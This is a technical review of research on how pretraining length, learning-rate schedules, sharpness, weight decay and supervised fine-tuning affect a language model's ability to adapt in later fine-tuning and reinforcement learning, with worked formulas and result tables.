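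To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own small models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each model had a complete run of its own, in which the learning rate fell to zero. They then damaged the weights in the simplest way possible, by adding random noise:

perturbed weights = original weights + ε, where ε ~ N(0, γ²Σ)

The noise ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. Σ describes how widely the weights varied at initialisation, so each layer gets noise in proportion to the spread of its starting weights, and γ sets the overall strength. Because Σ doesn't depend on training, models trained on 4 billion and 128 billion tokens get noise of the same size for a given γ.

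The same noise did more harm to models that had been pretrained longer. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity, and they measured it as the rise in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on web text. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so the perturbed model also improves. Later, the extra damage outweighs the improvement, so the perturbed model's error follows a U shape as pretraining tokens increase. With stronger noise, the error starts rising earlier, and with weak enough noise, it may not start rising within any realistic amount of pretraining.

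Fine-tuning, which moves the weights in a chosen direction instead of a random one, produced the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets, including mathematics, code and sentiment classification. At a fixed learning rate, the weights moved about equally far however long the model had been pretrained, but the models pretrained for longer lost more of their ability to predict web text.

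In practice, a developer would tune the learning rate for each checkpoint. If the best rate falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, the smaller updates make up for the model's greater sensitivity, and neither the new task nor old abilities get worse. If it falls slowly, performance on the new task may still improve while old abilities get worse. If it stays constant, both can get worse. The researchers show results for the 30M model on six datasets. Even with a tuned rate, longer pretraining led to worse performance on web text after fine-tuning on four of them, and worse performance on the new task itself for two.

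### Why extra learning can make a network fragile

Springer and colleagues also prove that overtraining occurs in a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to analyse. The network is trained to reproduce a linear map and learns the map's features (its singular values) one at a time, largest first, so it learns more features when pretraining is longer.

Suppose the network learns one more feature, of size σ, and then receives random noise of strength γ in both layers. In the idealised case, learning the feature changes the expected error after the noise by

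2*d*γ²σ − σ²

where *d* is the width of the network. The second term is the error that the new feature removes. The first is the extra damage, which arises because noise in one layer gets multiplied by the weights that carry the feature in the other. For large features the benefit is bigger. If 2*d*γ² is 0.5, a feature of size 2 lowers the error by 3 and a feature of size 1 lowers it by 0.5, but a feature of size 0.4 raises it by 0.04. Since the network learns the small features last, the final part of pretraining does net harm.

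For fine-tuning, the theory assumes that the new task uses the same features at different sizes. Any feature that pretraining hasn't learned stays at zero during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't distort it. Take a feature that should have size 1 for the old task and size 3 for the new one. A penalty of strength λ for moving away from the pretrained weights would leave it at about (3 + λ) ÷ (1 + λ). The squared errors from this one feature are then:

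| | Error on old task | Error on new task |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining stops before learning the feature | 1 | 9 |
| Pretraining learns it, fine-tuning has no penalty | 4 | 0 |
| Pretraining learns it, fine-tuning has a penalty of λ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a penalty, the longer-trained network ends up worse at the old task than if it had never learned the feature. The penalty prevents this, but the network then learns the new task less completely. Springer and colleagues found the same trade-off in real language models, where a small learning rate serves the same purpose as the penalty.

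In this example, longer pretraining makes the network much better at the new task. The theory describes fragility and gives no reason to expect a longer-trained network to struggle to learn. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) likewise describes overtrained models as more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones.

The experiments mostly fit that description. The image-task scores of OLMo-1B kept rising, which doesn't fit well with a loss of plasticity. Its lower AlpacaEval score is ambiguous, because answering instructions well also depends on the general abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. The best evidence of reduced plasticity, if plasticity means the final score, comes from the two small-model datasets where performance on the new task itself got worse. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related kind of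 fragility. In small vision models, longer pretraining made the outcome of fine-tuning less sensitive to small disturbances, but in OLMo and MultiBERT, a family of older language models, it could make the outcome more sensitive.

### Learning-rate decay

Lowering the learning rate during pretraining, rather than training on more tokens, may be what makes a model easier to damage in later fine-tuning. Neural networks often get sharper during training until they approach the highest sharpness at which gradient descent is stable, and then hover around it. Lowering the learning rate raises that limit, so the model can settle in a sharper place, where the same weight change does more damage. Nobody has proved that large language models behave this way, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, but their measurements are consistent with it.

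The researchers estimated sharpness in the public checkpoints of five language models by adding noise and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run before a final decay. Their sharpness stayed flat through the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began. When they fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints at a fixed learning rate, forgetting jumped at the same point.

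Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning-rate decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, though they say their evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' controlled runs all ended at a learning rate of zero, but they don't rule out this explanation. The schedule stretched with the length of the run, so a model trained on 128 billion tokens spent 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as one trained on 4 billion.

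Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* because they changed the learning rate schedule but kept the number of tokens the same. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using one of several standard decay schedules or a learning rate that stayed constant after a short warm-up. They then ran SFT on every model, searching separately for each one's best learning rate. The table gives the constant-rate model's average score minus that of the best decay-schedule model at the same point, in percentage points.

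| Training before SFT | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, pretraining only | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B, pretraining only | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, then 500 billion of mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The differences are small, but the ranking reverses in all six settings. The 1B models with decay were also two to three times as sharp as the one without. Across the schedules, sharper models tended to score lower after SFT (correlation −0.71), though there were few models.

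### Training for flatness

If sharpness makes a model fragile, training it to be flatter should help. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation that holds for small weight changes:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in the direction of the move)

A smaller learning rate reduces the first factor but also limits new learning somewhat. The researchers tried to reduce the second, mainly with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly in any direction while the loss stays low, but it doubles the computation per step.

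Several of the researchers had also worked on the original overtraining paper, so this study isn't an independent replication. But it compares models that had learned the new material equally well. After fine-tuning on code, pretraining loss rose by 0.5 in a 60-million-parameter model with ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 in one pretrained with SAM. SAM models also forgot less than ordinary models with the same pretraining loss, so their advantage didn't come merely from having learned less in pretraining. Higher peak learning rates and shorter decay periods also reduced forgetting, which supports Rofin and colleagues' account.

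SAM also reduced forgetting when Watts and colleagues applied it only near the end of pretraining. They took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and mid-trained it on 50 billion more, once with the standard optimizer and once with SAM. The SAM model scored slightly lower before fine-tuning, 42.9 against 43.2. It then forgot 31% less than the other model when fine-tuned on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on the instruction dataset Tülu 3. It also lost 40% less performance when the researchers rounded its weights to 4 bits to save memory, which involves no learning.

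Curvature seems to help identify which checkpoint is more fragile, but it is a poor guide to the amount of damage. Springer and colleagues found much more damage than curvature predicted when the weights moved far. Watts and colleagues usually found less than predicted, in other small models and on another dataset.

The way a developer switches to the new data matters as well. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned the OLMo-1B checkpoints with a mixture of the old and new objectives:

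loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

One experiment mixed pretraining data into the start of fine-tuning, raised the weight on the new data steadily from 0 to 1, and then continued on the new data alone. This gradual start reduced the harm from overtraining, so the harm depends partly on how fine-tuning is done, not only on the checkpoint. However, the method needs pretraining data, which an organisation adapting somebody else's model may not have.

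### Weight decay

Research on sharpness mostly examines what a model loses, but Han and colleagues examined what it can gain. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different amounts of weight decay, including the usual 0.1, and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The table shows which tested value gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average score after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets.

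| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The longest-trained model gives the clearest example of a worse base model doing better after fine-tuning. Its pretraining loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. The last figure corresponds to a perplexity about 10% higher than the first. Before fine-tuning, the version with a weight decay of 1.0 also got 56% right on a set of general benchmarks, against 61% for the version with 0.1. After fine-tuning on the reasoning datasets, both versions with stronger weight decay beat the one with 0.1.

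Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay during fine-tuning, producing 216 fine-tuned models, and stronger weight decay in pretraining still gave better results. A poor choice of fine-tuning settings therefore doesn't seem to explain the benefit. They also found the benefit in safety training, where they mixed a few hundred to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and scored the models' answers to harmful prompts.

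It is less certain why stronger weight decay works. With more of it, simple classifiers could identify the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the model's internal signals, and the model overfitted its training data less. Either change might help later learning, but Han and colleagues could not vary them separately. In some models, the gain in plasticity also came with greater loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning.

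These results cover much shorter training runs than the overtraining results. Even 140 tokens per parameter is about a twentieth of the amount at which OLMo-1B began to decline. The best weight decay had already dropped from 1.0 at 20 tokens per parameter to 0.3 at 140. Han and colleagues suggest that it may keep falling with longer training, and that a lower pretraining loss could matter more than plasticity for very large models.

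### From pretraining to added alignment stages

Whether alignment stages make a model more fragile, as longer pretraining can, depends on the cause. If the cause is the number of training tokens, alignment stages should add little fragility. OLMo-1B's decline appeared over an extra 740 billion pretraining tokens, and Olmo 3's entire post-training uses 6% as many. The plasticity scaling law for small GPT-style models supports the same conclusion.

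If learning-rate decay is what makes a model harder to fine-tune, even a short stage could have that effect. Yano and colleagues' mid-training experiments come closest to a test, because they insert a stage between pretraining and SFT. Among models pretrained at a constant learning rate, those whose rate decayed to zero during mid-training scored lower after SFT than those whose rate stayed constant, by 0.8 points for the 1B model and 2.5 points for the 8B model. So the learning-rate schedule in one stage can affect how well a model performs after the next, even when the earlier stage is short compared with pretraining.

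Alignment stages usually run at low learning rates. Han and colleagues pretrained OLMo-2 at a peak rate of 0.0004 and fine-tuned it at 0.00001, forty times lower. By Rofin and colleagues' reasoning, several successive stages at such rates could leave a model in a sharper region of the loss landscape than pretraining did. But low rates also mean smaller updates, which do less damage to a fragile model, so the net effect is uncertain. Mid-training keeps the next-token objective, while some alignment stages change it, which might affect sharpness differently.

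Springer and colleagues tracked general abilities acquired in pretraining, but a developer who adds a fourth alignment stage also wants to know what happens to the training from the first three. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) follows a 135-million-parameter model through pretraining, post-training and further fine-tuning. Mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining helped the model both retain what it had learned in post-training and learn the new material in the last step. Pretraining can therefore affect fine-tuning two steps later, but the experiment doesn't show the effect of extra alignment stages, because it varied the pretraining data and not the number of stages.

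None of these papers tested whether SFT, preference optimisation or reinforcement learning makes a checkpoint more sensitive to later changes. Watts and colleagues list preference optimisation and reinforcement learning as open questions, and Yano and colleagues leave learning-rate schedules across several post-training stages to future work.

A first test would take little compute, because the noise experiment needs no training. A researcher could add the same noise to Olmo 3's public checkpoint from each stage and measure how much worse each one becomes at predicting ordinary text and following instructions. If sensitivity rose from stage to stage, the next step would be to run a control with an equal amount of training on ordinary text and the same learning-rate schedule as the alignment stage. Without this control, the researcher could mistake fragility caused by the falling learning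 rate for an effect of alignment.

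## Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested how SFT affects later reinforcement learning by running the same reinforcement learning from several SFT checkpoints. A long SFT stage can raise a model's score before reinforcement learning but lower the score it reaches afterward. A shorter stage often helps, and some models make little progress in reinforcement learning without any SFT.

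### How GRPO learns from differences between answers

Most of these experiments use RLVR with an algorithm called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the model's answers with one another, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and an automatic check gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Every answer then gets an advantage:

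advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Many versions also divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Without that division, if two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

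Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p* and its answers are independent. The chance that a group of *g* answers gives no signal is then

*p*^*g* + (1 − *p*)^*g*

| Success rate on the problem | Groups of 8 that give no signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 8.3% | 50% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, treat an 8.3% chance of answering correctly as the danger threshold when the model writes answers in groups of eight. Below it, most groups contain no correct answer and so give the model nothing to learn from. Doubling the group to 16 answers lowers the threshold to 4.2%, but the model then has to write twice as much text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that a run on a task the model never solves looks the same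 as a run that is slow to start.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so a model's average success rate may not show how many of its groups are useful. If a model solves every problem half the time, nearly all its groups are useful. Its average would still be 50% if it always solved half the problems and never solved the rest, but none of its groups would be useful. SFT can push a model towards this second pattern by making its answers to each problem more alike.

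### Token entropy and Pass@k

Token entropy measures how undecided a model is about the next token:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, *p* is the probability the model gives that token, and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero if the model gives one token a probability of 1. It is 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens and 0.06 for a 99-to-1 choice. Researchers usually average it over many positions in a text. A model with low entropy will give much the same answer each time it is given the same prompt, but high entropy isn't always useful, since a model can spread its probability over several wrong answers.

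Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, its Pass@1 on that problem is 5% and its Pass@64 is 96%. To estimate Pass@k, researchers sample *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones and compute

Pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

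where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With one correct answer out of four, for example, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

At large *k*, Pass@k is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at least occasionally. GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces it. The two invented models above both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but Pass@64 is almost 100% for the one that solves every problem half the time and 50% for the other.

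### Two epochs of SFT compared with 32

In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), Runze Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, on 100,000 mathematics examples. They saved one checkpoint after 2 epochs (passes through the data) and another after 32, then ran the same GRPO reinforcement learning from each.

| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
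| Token entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| MATH-500 after reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 22.0 |

Judging only by MATH-500 scores after SFT, the checkpoints looked about equally good, or the 32-epoch one slightly better, but their entropies were very different. If the model always chose between just two tokens, an entropy of 0.184 would mean probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5%, and 0.024 would mean about 99.6% and 0.4%. The gap between Pass@1 and Pass@k on MATH-500 was also smaller after 32 epochs, at 11.2 points compared with 15.3.

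A ceiling effect can't explain the smaller gain, because the 32-epoch model had a lower final score and both models were far from a perfect score. Prior exposure to the test is also unlikely, since EvoLM's pretraining data excluded the evaluation problems. If plasticity is defined by final score, the longer SFT stage made the model less plastic, at least for this kind of training.

The cause is less clear. During reinforcement learning, the 32-epoch model had much larger gradients than the 2-epoch model, yet its weights moved less. The optimizer was a version of Adam, so large gradients don't necessarily produce large steps, and gradients that keep changing direction partly cancel out. Runze Liu and colleagues think that long SFT had moved the model into a sharper region of the loss. If so, a lower learning rate might have suited the 32-epoch model better, but they used the same rate for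 both models, so some of the difference in final scores could come from the learning rate.

The experiment was also deliberately extreme, with 32 epochs of SFT at a constant learning rate and without weight decay. In a second experiment, the researchers used a weight decay of 0.1 and trained Qwen3-8B to handle simulated customer-service requests with software tools. Both SFT and reinforcement learning used retail requests. After both stages, the heavily trained version completed 70.3% of the retail test tasks, against 78.3% for the moderately trained one. But it did better on airline requests, which neither stage had included (19.9% against 16.1%).

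### Repairing an overtrained checkpoint

Runze Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the 32-epoch checkpoint before reinforcement learning. They began by averaging its weights with those of the base model:

averaged weights = 0.5 × overtrained weights + 0.5 × base weights

This keeps the direction of the SFT weight update but halves its size. It resembles shrink-and-perturb, the remedy for warm starts, except that the weights shrink towards the base model instead of zero.

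The next step resets a small number of neurons. The researchers ran the base and overtrained models on sample answers and found the positions where the two models' entropies differed most. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the overconfident prediction at each one, and restored the top 1% of neurons to their base-model values. Many of these neurons were in the parts of the last few layers that compute attention keys and values. The whole repair took three minutes on a single graphics processor.

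The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and on three tests that mostly cover other subjects.

| Start of reinforcement learning | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Other tests before | Other tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 10.8 | 20.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| 32 epochs | 11.8 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| 32 epochs, averaged | not reported | 19.3 | not reported | 14.8 |
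| 32 epochs, averaged and reset | 8.1 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 15.3 |

The repair lowered the model's mathematics score by almost a third, but reinforcement learning then raised it above its level before the repair. Most of the benefit came from averaging. On mathematics, the repaired model nearly matched the model that had stopped SFT after two epochs.

The repaired model scored higher on the other three tests, but those scores are hard to interpret because the models usually did worse than guessing. The tests are multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 25% on two of them and 10% on the third. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect how often the models gave an answer that the grading program could read.

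That also weakens the researchers' claim that the repair does more than undo excess SFT. They point out that the repair raised the 2-epoch model's overall average after reinforcement learning from 17.0 to 17.6. But the whole increase came from the multiple-choice tests, while the mathematics average fell from 20.0 to 18.9. A developer who still has an earlier SFT checkpoint may do just as well starting from that one. The repair also requires the base model's weights.

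### SFT scores as a guide to the final result

Few developers would train for 32 epochs, so it matters whether ordinary amounts of SFT cause the same problem. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, varying the SFT data and the number of epochs. After each SFT run they applied GRPO and averaged the results on seven mathematics tests.

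In one setting, with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning (a correlation of about 0.66). Checkpoints with higher SFT scores tended to score higher after reinforcement learning, but not reliably enough to choose between checkpoints on that basis.

The effect of repeating the SFT data depended on the model. Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct's SFT score kept improving for up to four epochs, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. SFT greatly raised Qwen3-4B-Base's immediate score, but its score after reinforcement learning fell as SFT went on. For this model, reinforcement learning straight from the base checkpoint often worked better. However, Qwen's final score did improve when Kang and colleagues used only the longest worked solutions for SFT, or a mixture of the longest and shortest.

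Mistral and Llama had already been through instruction tuning, while the Qwen model was a base model. If the number of earlier stages were the main problem, an added round of SFT should have hurt Mistral and Llama more than Qwen. The three models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that every stage reduces adaptability.

In most of the experiments, two epochs of SFT on half the data beat one epoch on all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning. Both options used the same amount of compute, so in those experiments repeating examples helped more than adding new ones.

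Kang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out SFT examples and Pass@64 both predicted the final score better than the SFT score did. The held-out loss rises when a model begins to memorise its training data. The table shows how well each measure ranked checkpoints trained on the same SFT dataset, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Measured before reinforcement learning | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
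|---|---|---|
| SFT score (Pass@1) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Held-out loss is only useful for comparing checkpoints trained on similar data. For choosing between different SFT datasets, Pass@64 had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the final score, compared with about 0.7 for the SFT score. However, Pass@64 takes a lot of compute because the model has to answer every test problem at least 64 times.

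*SignalReasoner* (2026) describes a smaller case of this pattern in a 3-billion-parameter model for the mathematics of wireless signals. During SFT, the held-out loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684, then rose slightly to 0.71. Reinforcement learning gave noticeably worse results from the last checkpoint than from an earlier one, so the developers used an intermediate checkpoint. Even a slight rise in held-out loss may therefore be a reason to test earlier checkpoints.

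### Later tests of the explanation

Aphale and Liu looked for the same effect in programming. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 problems for 1 to 5.8 epochs, then ran identical GRPO training from five checkpoints, with three random seeds. As SFT got longer, Pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose from 15.1% to 18.7%, but the best Pass@10 during reinforcement learning fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, reached a best Pass@10 of 86% to 89% regardless of how long SFT lasted.

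They explain the difference by the 8.3% threshold. The larger model started at 35% or more and stayed well above it. In one run, the small model trained for 5.8 epochs of SFT dropped to a 2% success rate during reinforcement learning, and the formula predicts that 85% of groups give no signal at that rate. But the formula doesn't explain how the drop began. From the average success rates before reinforcement learning, it predicts that 19% of groups give no signal for the 5.8-epoch checkpoint and 27% for the 1-epoch checkpoint, so the checkpoint that later failed should have had slightly more signal at the start. Both figures underestimate the share of groups that give no signal, because the average hides problems that the model always or never solves.

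The harm was much smaller in a second evaluation, which used 128 answers per problem instead of 20. Pass@10 after reinforcement learning was 59.7% for the 1-epoch checkpoint, 64.3% for 1.9 epochs and 55.3% for 5.8 epochs. Reinforcement learning had lowered Pass@10 for all five of the small model's checkpoints, so the training run itself may have caused some of the harm.

Aphale and Liu also tried to restore entropy with label smoothing, which trains a model to give every token a little probability. The resulting checkpoint had the highest Pass@1 before reinforcement learning, at 60%, but its Pass@10 during reinforcement learning never exceeded 21.4%. Low entropy is thus a useful warning, but raising entropy doesn't help unless the extra probability goes to answers worth trying.

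Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, blame the content of SFT more than its length. SFT examples usually come from another model, and they can contain steps that the student model would almost never take. Reinforcement learning trains on the student's own answers, so it seldom revisits those steps, and the effort spent imitating them is largely wasted. The researchers' method, PEAR, gives each token in an example a weight that depends on how plausible the rest of the example is for the student:

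weight of a token = product, over all later tokens, of (probability under the student ÷ probability under the model that wrote the example)

If the student is half as likely as the original model to write each of the next three tokens, and equally likely to write the rest, the weight is 1/8. In practice, the researchers limit how large or small the weights can get.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 38.3% on logic puzzles after reinforcement learning when it was first trained with PEAR, and 13.1% when it was first trained with standard SFT on the same data. Another SFT method gave the model its highest score before reinforcement learning and its lowest afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also found that Pass@k did not always rank SFT methods correctly, which limits the usefulness of Kang and colleagues' predictor.

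Other methods restrict how far SFT can move the model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a model trained this way kept higher entropy and performed better after reinforcement learning than one trained with standard SFT. *PriFT* (2026), which guides SFT with the pretrained model's own probabilities, reports that Qwen3-8B-Base scored about 5 points higher after reinforcement learning than with the best alternative. How well SFT prepares a model for reinforcement learning can therefore depend on the SFT training objective.

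### When reinforcement learning needs SFT first

A model that almost never solves a task gives GRPO little to reinforce, but SFT can produce the first successes. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT followed by reinforcement learning with methods that mix imitation and reinforcement learning from the start. Llama-3.1-8B began reinforcement learning with a reward of about 60% after SFT, whereas with the mixed methods it began near zero and improved slowly. Its final average on mathematics tests was 43.7 with SFT first and at most 21.5 with any mixed method.

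Qwen2.5-Math-7B was pretrained on far more mathematics, and the usual sequence of SFT then RL scored higher by a smaller margin, 57.0 to 53.2. SFT alone scored 52.2, so the model could still improve after SFT.

Earlier papers had reported that mixed methods were better than a separate SFT stage followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues traced much of this advantage to two software bugs that weakened the SFT models used for comparison. The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. With certain memory-saving settings, DeepSpeed discarded all but the first part of the data meant for each update.

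The other bug gave some examples too much weight and others too little. It was also in LLaMA-Factory, the program that both Kang's and Runze Liu's groups used for SFT on mathematics. The bug may have affected their scores, but it would have done so in short and long SFT runs alike, so it probably doesn't explain why longer runs did worse.

SFT can also teach a model the format that a task requires. In *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents in several stages, a model trained with reinforcement learning on search tasks without SFT produced fewer valid outputs and ran out of space more often. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Llama model needed SFT to learn to produce diagrams of business processes. For a Qwen model that could already write in nearly the right format, SFT was largely redundant and was associated with less accurate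 content. But in *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to recommend products, adding SFT improved the ranking score in all four product categories, in one of them from 0.709 to 0.818.

Reinforcement learning can work on some base models without SFT if the task is easy enough. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to intermediate checkpoints, with and without SFT first. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, reinforcement learning alone raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-token checkpoint from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from such early checkpoints failed. From 10 billion tokens on, it matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH problems, it was less effective than SFT.

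The two routes also affected variety differently. Reinforcement learning raised both Pass@1 and Pass@32 when it started from the base model. After SFT, it raised Pass@1 but lowered Pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT is what restricts the model's exploration.

The setup may exaggerate this, because both stages used the same questions and SFT showed the model one worked solution to each. When SFT used all the available solutions, about 23 per question, SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest Pass@1 of any method. The same SFT without reinforcement learning gave the highest Pass@32, so the reinforcement learning still reduced variety. SFT can avoid narrowing a model much if its examples are varied, but many developers don't have 23 good solutions to every problem.

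### Whether the stage itself does harm

In an experiment with a much larger model, both too little and too much SFT caused reinforcement learning to fail. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run code while solving mathematics problems. They started reinforcement learning after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT, and only the run from the 8-epoch checkpoint succeeded. After one epoch, the model called the tool often but used it badly, and reinforcement learning amplified this misuse until the run collapsed. The run from the 16-epoch checkpoint also collapsed, although that checkpoint had a higher Pass@1 than the 8-epoch one.

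The Qwen3 model had already been post-trained for long reasoning, but it still learned from eight more epochs of SFT and then improved through reinforcement learning. The final model scored 99.2% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. The earlier post-training had therefore not eliminated the model's ability to adapt.

Together, the experiments suggest that most of the harm comes from too much SFT or unsuitable examples. For many models and tasks, reinforcement learning works better after some SFT than after none, which would not be expected if the stage were harmful in itself. Qwen3-4B-Base is the main exception, since most of the SFT that Kang and colleagues gave it lowered its final score. A developer whose base model already solves the task fairly often and uses the right format should therefore also try reinforcement learning without SFT.

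No single number of epochs is safe for every model. Mistral stopped benefiting after two, while the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needed more than one and did well with eight. The datasets and learning rates also differed, so epoch counts aren't comparable across experiments. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends choosing a checkpoint by both its current performance and how it is likely to respond to further training.

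Nearly all these experiments measured mathematics, code or tool use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence about alignment. Its developers predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning from how common they were after SFT and how strongly the reward favoured them, and they compared the predictions with the results of 318 training runs. Their equation for the speed of change contains the factor

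π × (1 − π)

where π is the share of responses that show the behaviour. The factor is 0.25 if half the responses show it and about 0.01 if 99% do. If SFT has made a behaviour almost universal, reinforcement learning will therefore be slow to change it at first. This protects good behaviour, but it also makes a fault that SFT has firmly established harder to remove.

The same difficulty may not arise if the next stage is more SFT, which supplies the right answer. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token, so it is largest when that probability is low. An overtrained checkpoint might therefore respond poorly to reinforcement learning but still learn well from new examples. Runze Liu's and Kang's groups followed SFT only with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether long SFT reduces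 a model's ability to learn in general or mainly its ability to explore.

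## Whether instruction tuning helps or hinders the next fine-tuning

Anyone adapting an open model to a new field can often start from either the base model or its instruction-tuned version. Results from experiments comparing the two seem to conflict. In some, the tuned model learns faster and ends with a higher score. In others, training the tuned model directly makes it worse, and it works better to train the base model on the new material and then add the resulting weight update to the tuned model.

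These results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different comparisons. Most of the studies that favour the tuned model compare two checkpoints after both have trained on something new. The studies that favour the base model compare two ways of updating a tuned model, and the recommended grafted model keeps some or all of its post-training. Together, the experiments suggest that tuned models can still learn well, but that training them directly on unsuitable data overwrites part of what they learned in post-training.

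### Early evidence for the tuned model

Much of the early evidence comes from T5, a family of Google language models, and Flan-T5, the same models after instruction tuning on more than 1,800 tasks. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned both on one task at a time. Flan-T5 performed better, both on tasks included in its instruction tuning and on tasks left out of it. The researchers also tracked accuracy during training on five of the left-out tasks, and Flan-T5 improved faster and reached a higher peak on all five.

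A model that had lost plasticity would have done the opposite. But Flan-T5 had part of its lead before fine-tuning began. On some tasks, usually those with little training data, it did better without any further training than T5 did after training on the task. With more than 1,800 tasks in the collection, a held-out task is also likely to resemble some that Flan-T5 was trained on.

The benefit may be smaller today. T5 learned from web text, whereas recent base models, such as Olmo 3's, have already been trained on instruction examples. These models have less to learn from instruction tuning about following requests, so it may also do less to prepare them for the next task.

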